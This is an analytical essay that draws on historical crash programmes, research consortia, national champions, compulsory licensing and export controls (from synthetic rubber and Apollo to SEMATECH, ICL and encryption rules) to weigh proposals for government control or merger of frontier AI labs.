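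Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, called the programme a failure by its own standards. Planners wanted 596,000 tons in 1943, when they expected the largest battles, and got 217,235. They had relied heavily on new petroleum-based processes, which competed with aviation fuel for raw materials and equipment. Plants that made the main ingredient from alcohol, a simpler method already proven abroad, supplied more than four fifths of it that year and eventually ran at up to twice their planned capacity. Solo thought that only the delay of the invasion of France until 1944 had spared the Allies a crisis. His verdict is harsh, since even the 1943 output was over 900 times that of 1941, but he shows how badly experts can misjudge how long a new process will take.

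His findings on research matter more for AI. The companies pooled their patents and technical knowledge, and the government paid each operator a fixed fee per pound of product and a fixed royalty. A company that invented a better process therefore earned nothing extra. By 1952 the government had spent $40.9 million on rubber research, about 60% of it at private companies.

The two most important advances of those years came from companies outside the subsidised programme. Phillips Petroleum developed "cold rubber", a rubber made at lower temperatures that gives longer-lasting tyres. B. F. Goodrich had held nine patents on such a process since before the war, but had put them in the pool and told Solo it had no interest in developing the idea. A Goodrich chemist, Emmet Pfau, worked out how to mix oil into tougher rubber, which made a better tread for perhaps 20% less in materials. When his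 managers showed no interest either, he took the idea to General Tire, which developed it. The government later brought Phillips and General Tire into its programme, and Solo found no further important inventions from either.

Two inventions are a small sample, and a company may not repeat its best idea. But Solo's explanation fits both the payment rules and what Goodrich's researchers told him. He also points out that General Tire's partner in developing the oil process, Polymer, was owned by the Canadian government but had to make a profit to survive, so public ownership itself may not be to blame. An American AI project that paid every lab a fixed fee would repeat the mistake made with rubber. It could instead pool methods and still reward invention, for example by giving the team behind a better technique more chips or a share of the savings.

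### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. NASA managed the programme, but companies such as Boeing, North American Aviation and Grumman built the rockets and spacecraft. At its peak Apollo employed about 400,000 people, most of them working for contractors. NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first landing, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

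Politicians often add that the space race made the whole economy more inventive, which is hard to test because NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at aerospace and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, looked for spending that came from the rivalry with the Soviet Union rather than from local prospects. According to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which American counties specialised in space technology before the race began. They followed those industries from 1947 to 1992.

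Research by NASA's contractors raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. The effect on the economy as a whole was "only modest", and according to the American Economic Association's account, the spending did not bring long-term productivity gains. Earlier work by the same economists had estimated a large economic return on this research, so their results depend on the method used. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor, one of the economists, teaches, says Apollo achieved its mission without driving innovation across the economy. This is a reason to judge a national AI project by whether it reaches its own goal, and to discount promises about side benefits.

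### Research contracts and secrecy orders

The best evidence for lasting benefits comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a much less centralised programme. From 1940 to 1945, OSRD and its predecessor signed more than 2,200 research contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, with 461 companies, universities and other organisations. The work included radar and mass-produced penicillin. Many contractors kept the patent rights to their inventions.

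Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compared "clusters", each consisting of one field of technology in one county. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(patents) = *a* + *d* + *β* ln(*S*)

where *S* is the share of the cluster's patents in 1941–48 that came from OSRD research, *a* is the cluster's usual level of patenting and *d* is the national level that year. They estimated *β* separately for each year. If the OSRD had merely chosen places that were already growing faster, *β* would have been rising before the war. It was flat until 1940. By 1960, clusters with twice the OSRD share produced about 20% more patents a year, relative to pre-war levels, and by 1970 about 30% more. The most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50% more than those with no OSRD patents.

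A flat trend before the war does not rule out other wartime shocks, so Gross and Sampat tested several. Later government contracts did not explain the result, since it was similar in clusters that had many government-funded patents after the war and those that had few. Most of the growth came from organisations that had not been OSRD contractors, including new companies and companies that had moved in. Some of this growth may have drawn activity away from other parts of the country. But American patenting in the most heavily funded fields also grew over 50% more than patenting in Britain and France, so relocation within the United States cannot explain all of the growth.

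Nearly all the gains went to the 5% of counties that had been most inventive in the 1930s. Gross and Sampat also question how far the result applies to today's larger and more global research system. Even so, the OSRD, the programme with the best-documented long-term benefits, paid hundreds of independent organisations and let many of them profit from their work. This is better evidence for publicly funding AI research than for merging the labs, although nobody can observe what a merged OSRD would have achieved.

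During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and it lifted the orders in bulk when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) compares firms that received many of these orders with firms that received few. The firms that received many moved their patenting out of the fields the orders covered, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

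Gross also found that patents kept secret for a long time drew fewer citations from later inventors. According to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), the secrecy did keep the inventions out of enemy hands, as intended.

Gross and Sampat found that the fields with the most wartime research grew after the war, which is evidence against falling military demand as another reason firms left these fields. Secrecy would probably do less harm in AI, because frontier labs already publish little about their methods. It would do more harm if it also stopped labs from selling their models, as the wartime orders stopped some inventors from selling their inventions.

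### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the government's wartime monopoly over atomic research and development to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Private companies could work for the commission but could not own a reactor or its fuel.

The government's nuclear monopoly served the armed forces well. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. Civilian power came more slowly. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger plant in 1956. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not start up until December 1957. Part of the delay was due to cheap coal, which left American utilities with little need for a new source of electricity. Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by letting companies own reactors under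 licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

By then the Navy had largely settled which reactor the companies would build. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, had chosen a light-water design, which uses ordinary water to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. His team adapted a reactor design for an aircraft carrier to build the Shippingport power station, according to *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* in Physics Today. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this head start let light water dominate the civilian market even though engineers considered other designs better.

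Suppose each doubling in the number of reactors built cuts the cost of the next one by 10%. The first light-water reactor costs 100, and the first reactor of a better design would cost 90. If the Navy pays for the early light-water reactors, the sixteenth costs only 66. A utility will then buy light water rather than pay 90 for the first reactor of the better design, although the sixteenth reactor of that design would have cost 59.

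Nuclear Engineering International agrees that light water was not the obvious choice, and that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. But Cowan's case depends on the other designs being better, which is hard to establish because nobody built them in similar numbers. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors and suffered long delays, and France gave them up for light water around 1969. AI developers can also change a model's design in months, whereas a reactor runs for decades. Lock-in is a greater risk for specialised chips and data centres, which a national project would order years in advance.

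### The failures that nobody cites

People who propose a new Manhattan Project rarely mention the crash programmes that failed. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The armed forces wanted it, and General Electric and Pratt & Whitney worked on the engines, but the shielding needed to protect the crew was too heavy. Kennedy cancelled the programme two months before he announced the goal of landing on the Moon. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies produce at least 500,000 barrels of oil substitutes a day by 1987. Oil prices fell, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986, after it had achieved almost none of that output.

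Some foreign crash programmes failed too. Germany and Japan both tried and failed to build atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights. Supporters of centralisation can fairly reply that rival Soviet design teams had divided the money and that Germany never settled on a coherent plan. But the American nuclear-powered bomber failed despite having a clear goal and a single customer. Estimating the odds for an AI project would require a list of crash programmes compiled without regard to how they ended, rather than the famous successes alone.

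### How far frontier AI fits

The successes had five conditions in common, at least while they lasted, and frontier AI meets few of them fully.

| Condition | In the successful programmes | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed goal | A bomb, a tonnage of rubber, a landing | Rivals raise the standard every few months |
| One customer | The government | Mostly companies and the public |
| Known science | Basic principles known, engineering uncertain | More compute helps, but nobody can predict every result |
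| No need for a mass market | The government paid for everything | Sales help pay for the next model |
| Willing contractors | Yes, after some persuasion | Some labs, on some terms |

The most important difference between these crash programmes and AI development is the goal. A bomb keeps its value once it works, whereas AI models, like the computers of France's Plan Calcul, soon fall behind. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is much stronger for someone who expects superintelligence to give its first owner a permanent advantage, because AI development would then have a definite end point. Even so, there is no agreed test for reaching superintelligence, whereas NASA could confirm that it had landed on the Moon.

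The Manhattan Project and an AI project differ less in scientific certainty than they appear to. Groves told DuPont on 1 December 1942 to start designing plutonium plants, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first sustained chain reaction. He dealt with the uncertainty by funding several methods. An AI project could do the same, but each additional method would take chips from the others, and the purpose of merging the labs is to concentrate chips.

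Companies often joined the Manhattan Project "kicking and screaming", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014). Elsewhere, the museum reports that DuPont's president compared the job to building a perpetual-motion machine. The company thought it unlikely that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945, but it agreed because the country was at war and Groves appealed to its patriotism. A US president who wanted to merge the AI labs in peacetime would have a weaker appeal to make, and researchers who disagreed could start a company or move abroad.

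Gosling notes that secrecy also let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, and he could count on money as long as the White House supported him. No AI project would have that freedom, because Congress would have to debate a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and members would want some of the data centres in their own states.

The crash-programme approach suits some parts of the AI industry much better than it suits developing the AI models themselves. A power station, a secure building or a chip factory has a fixed specification, engineers know roughly how to build it, and the government can guarantee to buy what it produces. Gosling calls the Manhattan Project as much a triumph of engineering as of science, and Groves spent most of his money on production plants. A crash programme to build power and secure sites for several competing labs would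 copy what Groves did best, without requiring officials to choose which lab's research to continue.

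## What consortia, national champions and pressure on leading firms achieved

Most proposals for controlling AI labs are much more modest than a crash programme, and their closest precedents come from peacetime. Governments have paid rival companies to share research and merged them into national champions, which are firms a government favours so that they can compete abroad. They have also made a dominant company license its inventions and restricted exports of advanced products.

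### Why the statistics mislead

Subsidies and mergers of this kind are forms of industrial policy, which *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines as policy that explicitly tries to change the structure of the economy for a public goal. Many economists dismissed industrial policy, partly because the industries that received the most support often performed worst. Juhász and colleagues show that this pattern does not establish whether the support worked.

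Their argument starts from market failure, which occurs when companies do too little of something because others get much of the benefit. Research that competitors can copy is an example. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, is

performance = 10 × (1 − *f* × (1 − *s*)) − 5*s*²

Here *f* is the severity of the market failure, *s* is the share of it that a subsidy corrects, and 5*s*² is the subsidy's cost. An honest, well-informed government would set *s* equal to *f*.

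| | Mild market failure (*f* = 0.2) | Severe market failure (*f* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without a subsidy | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Best subsidy (*s*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Performance with that subsidy | 8.2 | 5.8 |

An industry with a larger subsidy can still perform worse than others, even if the subsidy helped it a great deal. A corrupt government that subsidised its friends' badly run companies would also produce a correlation between larger subsidies and worse performance. Comparisons of AI labs could mislead in the same way. If officials intervene mainly at labs with serious problems, those labs may later fall behind because of the problems rather than the intervention.

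Newer studies look for cases where government support began for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. South Korea promoted heavy industry in the 1970s because its leaders wanted to make their own weapons. Output and productivity rose in the favoured industries, and the companies that bought from them benefited too. In the nineteenth century, North American shipbuilders with some protection from British competition learned to build metal ships, but there is little sign that they became competitive abroad.

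Juhász and colleagues conclude that the newer evidence is much more favourable to industrial policy than the old. They also admit that studying accidental support reveals little about how well politicians choose what to support. Much of the favourable evidence comes from countries catching up with technology that others already had. South Korea knew what a modern steel mill looked like, whereas the leading American AI labs have nobody ahead of them to copy. This evidence may therefore be a better guide to what state support could do for China than for the United States.

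US industrial policy has a mixed record. In *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020*, Hufbauer and Jung graded 18 cases and found that support for research and development had by far the best results, while choosing a single firm to advance a technology worked inconsistently. The grades are their own judgements, and 18 cases are too few to reliably estimate how often any one type of policy succeeds.

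### SEMATECH and the American chip industry

In the early 1980s Japanese chipmakers took much of the world market from American ones, and the Pentagon worried about depending on foreign chips. In 1987 a group of American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. It soon had 14 members and a budget of about $200 million a year, roughly half of it from the Defense Department. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million each, and lent engineers to a shared site in Texas. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing methods and equipment, while its members kept competing to design and sell chips.

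Industry ran the consortium. The Pentagon's research agency had one nonvoting seat on the board, and the money came as grants without fixed technical targets, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*. This let managers shift early on from joint research among chipmakers to helping their equipment suppliers.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested what the public money had achieved by comparing research spending at six members and 65 other companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each company's age and usual spending. Members should have spent more if the subsidy had persuaded them to do research that others could copy, and less if they had merely pooled experiments that each would have done anyway. In the second case, they would have had good reason to cooperate without a subsidy.

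SEMATECH membership is estimated to have reduced companies' research spending by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991 the six members spent $2.2 billion on research, and without SEMATECH they would have spent about $300 million more. This saving was larger than SEMATECH's budget, which is possible because one shared experiment can replace several identical ones.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious errors in this study. One estimate published as a cut of 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01, and 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design semiconductors. With better data, SEMATECH still seemed to reduce its members' research spending, but the margins of error were large. They also rejected the study's conclusion about subsidies, arguing that sharing costs can increase research. If two companies share the cost of the first three steps of a project, each may be able to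 afford a fourth step that neither would have reached alone.

They thought the best evidence of SEMATECH's value was that members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. But three companies had left by early 1993, complaining that the consortium had begun to hand out cash to equipment makers, and smaller chipmakers said they could neither afford the fees nor spare their best engineers.

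SEMATECH's part in the revival of American chipmaking is much harder to establish. CSIS gives it considerable credit. But as Irwin and Klenow point out, the dollar also fell, a trade agreement restrained Japanese competition, and demand moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American companies were strong. Profits began to recover in 1988, probably too soon for new research to have made much difference. SEMATECH also put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of chip-printing machines, which closed anyway.

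The AI labs could copy SEMATECH by pooling their work on security, on detecting distillation or on testing for dangerous abilities. They would all benefit, and they would not have to agree on how to build a model. Pooling would save less work than it appears to if the labs already do this work in different ways and learn from the differences.

### Japan's success and its failure

SEMATECH's founders were partly copying Japan. From 1976 to 1980 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five electronics companies together to develop very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technique of putting many thousands of components on one chip. The government paid roughly 40% of the project's cost of about ¥70 billion. The companies did most of the work in their own laboratories, while a joint laboratory of about 100 researchers concentrated on manufacturing problems that all five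 shared.

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips. Flamm and Wang note that people in both countries believed the VLSI project had greatly improved Japanese technology. But the companies were also investing a lot of their own money, so nobody can say how much the project added. The Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* accepts that subsidies won Japan market share in older products such as memory chips, but argues that MITI largely missed the fastest-growing parts of the market.

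In 1982 MITI began the Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse with people. The ten-year project cost about $400 million. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down, and designed special machines to draw many conclusions at once. The machines worked, but few customers wanted them. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special hardware offered little advantage, and AI research was moving towards systems that learn from data. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone.

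The VLSI and Fifth Generation projects both had public money, the same ministry and many of the same companies. The VLSI project helped companies make a product they already sold, but with circuits that were finer by a known amount. In the Fifth Generation project, officials and researchers had to guess what computers would be like ten years later. A government that chose one design for future AI models would be making a similar guess.

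The Fifth Generation project also frightened Japan's competitors. The United States responded with a Strategic Computing programme, on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain started its own programme of joint research. A national project that fails can therefore leave a country worse off against its rivals, because its announcement may lead them to spend more.

### Merging companies into a champion

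In 1968 Harold Wilson's government tried to meet American competition by encouraging Britain's main computer makers to merge as International Computers Limited (ICL). It put in £17 million through grants and by buying about a tenth of the shares. ICL was then the largest computer maker outside the United States, but it had inherited two incompatible families of machines. It had to support both while designing a third, which did not appear until 1974.

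Government departments favoured ICL when they bought large computers, but it still could not match IBM. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government, which disliked such rescues, guaranteed £200 million of loans to keep ICL in business. Japan's Fujitsu bought 80% of the company in 1990. ICL lasted longer than many European computer makers, and its predecessors might have failed sooner without the merger. But the merger used up years of engineering work in a fast-moving industry, and merging AI labs that use different chips and software would use up a similar amount.

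At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told leaders of American defence companies that the shrinking budget could not support them all and encouraged them to merge. The Pentagon later reported that the number of main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five and that three sources supplied 90% of missiles, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security* (2022). In *The Myths of the Last Supper*, Mullins (2025) argues that budget cuts, foreign competition and financial pressure would have led to mergers anyway, and that the Pentagon at most sped them up.

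Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, estimated the effects of mergers by comparing markets that each merger affected to different degrees. If two companies both sold radar but only one sold trucks, for example, their merger removed a competitor only in radar. When two companies that each held 10% of a market merged, the share of spending awarded without competition or after a single bid rose by an estimated seven percentage points. The share spent on cost-plus contracts, which repay a company's costs and add a fee, rose by an estimated five points.

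Costs did not rise significantly. Carril and Duggan attribute this to the Pentagon's bargaining power, because a company that overcharges its only customer risks losing the next contract. This is evidence against the assumption that a merger always makes the government pay more. The study did not measure whether the mergers made weapons less inventive, or whether factories could expand in a war. Most of an AI lab's customers are companies and individuals without such bargaining power, so a merged lab could raise its prices for them even if the Pentagon got a good deal.

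### China's shipyards

In its 2006 plan, China's government named shipbuilding a strategic industry and set out to make it the largest in the world. It subsidised new shipyards, investment and production. After the 2008 financial crisis, when ship prices collapsed, it stopped encouraging new shipyards and drew up a "white list" of existing ones that would get priority for government support.

China's shipbuilding policy met its own goals. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) found that it greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market, but produced poor returns and left shipyards idle. *Industrial policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2019), which summarised earlier results, put the subsidies at about 550 billion yuan between 2006 and 2013. The policy raised China's market share by more than 40%, and about 70% of the extra output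 replaced ships that other countries would have built. Chinese shipbuilders gained only about 145 billion yuan in profit, or 26% of the subsidies.

Most of the money went to new shipyards, the most wasteful way to spend it. The white list also left out the most efficient companies. In *China's Industrial Policy*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur think that a wish for market share could justify the production and investment subsidies, but not those for new entrants.

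An economist would call most of this a loss, but a government competing with Japan or the United States might call it a success because its rivals lost orders and it gained shipyards that could also build warships. Beijing could make the same choice in AI and subsidise the use of cheap Chinese models in foreign offices. American officials could be wrong to expect waste to defeat such a policy, since it did not stop China from taking the shipbuilding market.

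### Making Bell share its patents

Pressure on a leading company has sometimes helped its country. In the 1950s the Bell System ran most American telephone service, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. The Justice Department had sued it in 1949 for shutting other companies out of the telephone equipment market. Under a 1956 settlement, Bell kept its telephone business but had to stay out of most other industries and license all its existing patents, about 7,800, without royalties.

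*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. The settlement led to a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's patents, but only outside telecommunications. The 2017 working-paper version put the overall increase at 17% and traced it mainly to young and small companies. Free use of the patents did little for companies that wanted to make telephone equipment, probably because Bell still controlled the network operators that would have bought it.

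Bell could bear the loss because its telephone customers paid for its research through regulated prices. An AI lab has no guaranteed income, and might invest less if it expected the government to give its inventions away. The settlement also opened up patents, which are public, whereas frontier labs keep their best methods secret. An order to license those methods widely would reveal them to anyone who could get a copy, including Chinese competitors. Bell's technology had reached Japan even before the settlement, when the company that became Sony bought a licence to make transistors.

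The Bell case is therefore good evidence for spreading technology widely at home when it is already public, but weaker evidence for forcing a lab to share its secrets. An order to share techniques only with other American labs would limit leaks, but it would also exclude most of the small companies that accounted for Bell's 17%.

### American satellites after 1999

In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying an American-built satellite, and American companies helped investigate the failure. Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles. A law that took effect in March 1999 put commercial communications satellites and their parts under the same export rules as weapons. American manufacturers then needed State Department licences even for sales to allies.

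Their share of the world market fell, but estimates of the fall differ widely. The aerospace industry often quotes a drop from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Another industry series, based on manufacturing revenue, shows a fall from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s. A few large orders can change the share sharply in a single year, so averages over several years are more reliable.

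The rules explain only part of the fall. In a Commerce Department survey, American space companies blamed them for about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. World revenue from making satellites was around $10 billion a year, so the lost sales equalled about six percentage points of the market, less than a third of the smaller estimate of the fall. The survey probably missed foreign customers who never asked an American company for an offer, but the companies also wanted the rules relaxed and so had reason to blame them.

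Other events hurt American manufacturers at the same time. The telecommunications boom ended, and the satellite telephone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, which discouraged orders for the large groups of satellites that American companies had been building. European manufacturers were also improving. But France's Alcatel was clearly responding to the rules when it offered a satellite advertised as free of controlled American parts, which it sold to Chinese customers. China also built its own communications satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela. Congress let the president relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to ordinary export licensing in late 2014, more than 15 years after the law took effect.

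### Encryption in the 1990s

The restrictions on encryption are a closer match for AI models than those on satellites, because software is easier to copy. In the early 1990s American rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys allowed within the US were far beyond such an attack.

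A group of large American computer makers warned that the encryption controls could cost the industry up to $60 billion in yearly revenue by 2000. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, estimated that the industry would lose at least a few hundred million dollars a year. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

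The disaster did not happen, and American companies still dominated the world software market when the Clinton administration dropped most of the controls in January 2000. Most customers chose a browser or an office program for reasons other than encryption, and many accepted weaker encryption. Some foreign companies did benefit, including South Africa's Thawte, which sold the digital certificates that identify secure websites. An American competitor, VeriSign, agreed to buy it in December 1999 for $575 million. If the controls had lasted another ten years, when shopping and banking were moving online, the losses could have been much larger.

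The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, as American intelligence agencies wanted, but they also left a weakness at home. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, and that about a third of secure websites were vulnerable. A deliberately weakened export version of an AI model could create similar problems if American companies came to share it with their foreign partners.

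### What the cases have in common

| Case | Form of control | Goal | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Subsidised consortium | Better chip manufacturing | Kept | Cheaper research; uncertain part in the revival |
| VLSI project | Subsidised consortium | Better chip manufacturing | Kept | Japanese lead in memory chips |
| Fifth Generation | State-led research project | A new kind of computer | Kept in the market, but one main design | Working machines, few customers |
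| ICL | State-backed merger | A rival to IBM | Mostly removed at home | Rescue, then foreign ownership |
| Defence mergers | Official encouragement | Lower overheads | Reduced | Fewer bids, no significant rise in costs |
| Chinese shipbuilding | Subsidies, then a list of favoured firms | World market share | Increased, then reduced | Large share, poor returns |
| Bell settlement | Compulsory licensing | A more open equipment market | Increased outside telecommunications | 17% more follow-on invention |
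| Satellite controls | Export licences | Keep technology from China | Foreign rivals helped | Lost share, partly for other reasons |
| Encryption controls | Limits on exported products | Keep strong encryption from foreigners | Foreign rivals helped a little | American dominance survived |

Governments did best when they helped several competing companies with a shared problem, or let new companies use existing inventions. The VLSI project, SEMATECH and the Bell settlement fit this pattern, while ICL is an example of the harm done by replacing competitors with a single company.

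Other cases do not fit this pattern well. Japan's computer companies kept competing during the Fifth Generation project, but their competition did not help a research programme built on the wrong design. The defence mergers reduced competition without clearly raising costs. China gained its shipbuilding industry despite enormous waste. Competition is therefore a useful safeguard but does not guarantee success, and a state that will pay enough can sometimes succeed without being efficient. As with the crash programmes, the famous cases may not be typical.

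Thierer of the R Street Institute bases his case against government ownership partly on the history of communications technology. ICL supports his case. The Bell settlement is harder to fit, because the government forced a leading company to give up some of its property and other companies invented more as a result. He could fairly answer that regulators had protected Bell's telephone monopoly. The Cato Institute's *Questioning Industrial Policy* adds that supporters of industrial policy often leave the term undefined, which lets them ignore failures and claim false successes. This criticism applies to some of the credit given to SEMATECH, but critics can use the same vagueness to add to their list of failures.

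The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, distrusts industrial policy for a different reason. It argues that talk of a race with China helps the dominant AI firms win public support and escape regulation. If it is right, a national champion might use its importance to national security to avoid the control officials hoped to gain.

Juhász and colleagues answer the complaint that governments cannot pick winners by arguing that they only need to be able to drop losers. The US Energy Department guaranteed a loan to the solar company Solyndra, which failed, and made a similar commitment to Tesla, which did not. The gains from a few successes can cover the losses from many failures if the government stops supporting the failures in time, but officials kept backing Solyndra long after its prospects had gone.

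By this test, how easily a government can reverse a measure matters as much as how severe it is. The Commerce Department imposed its June 2026 order on Anthropic by letter and withdrew it after 18 days. Congress wrote the satellite rules into law, and they stayed in force for years after French and Chinese companies began satellite sales that the rules could not stop.
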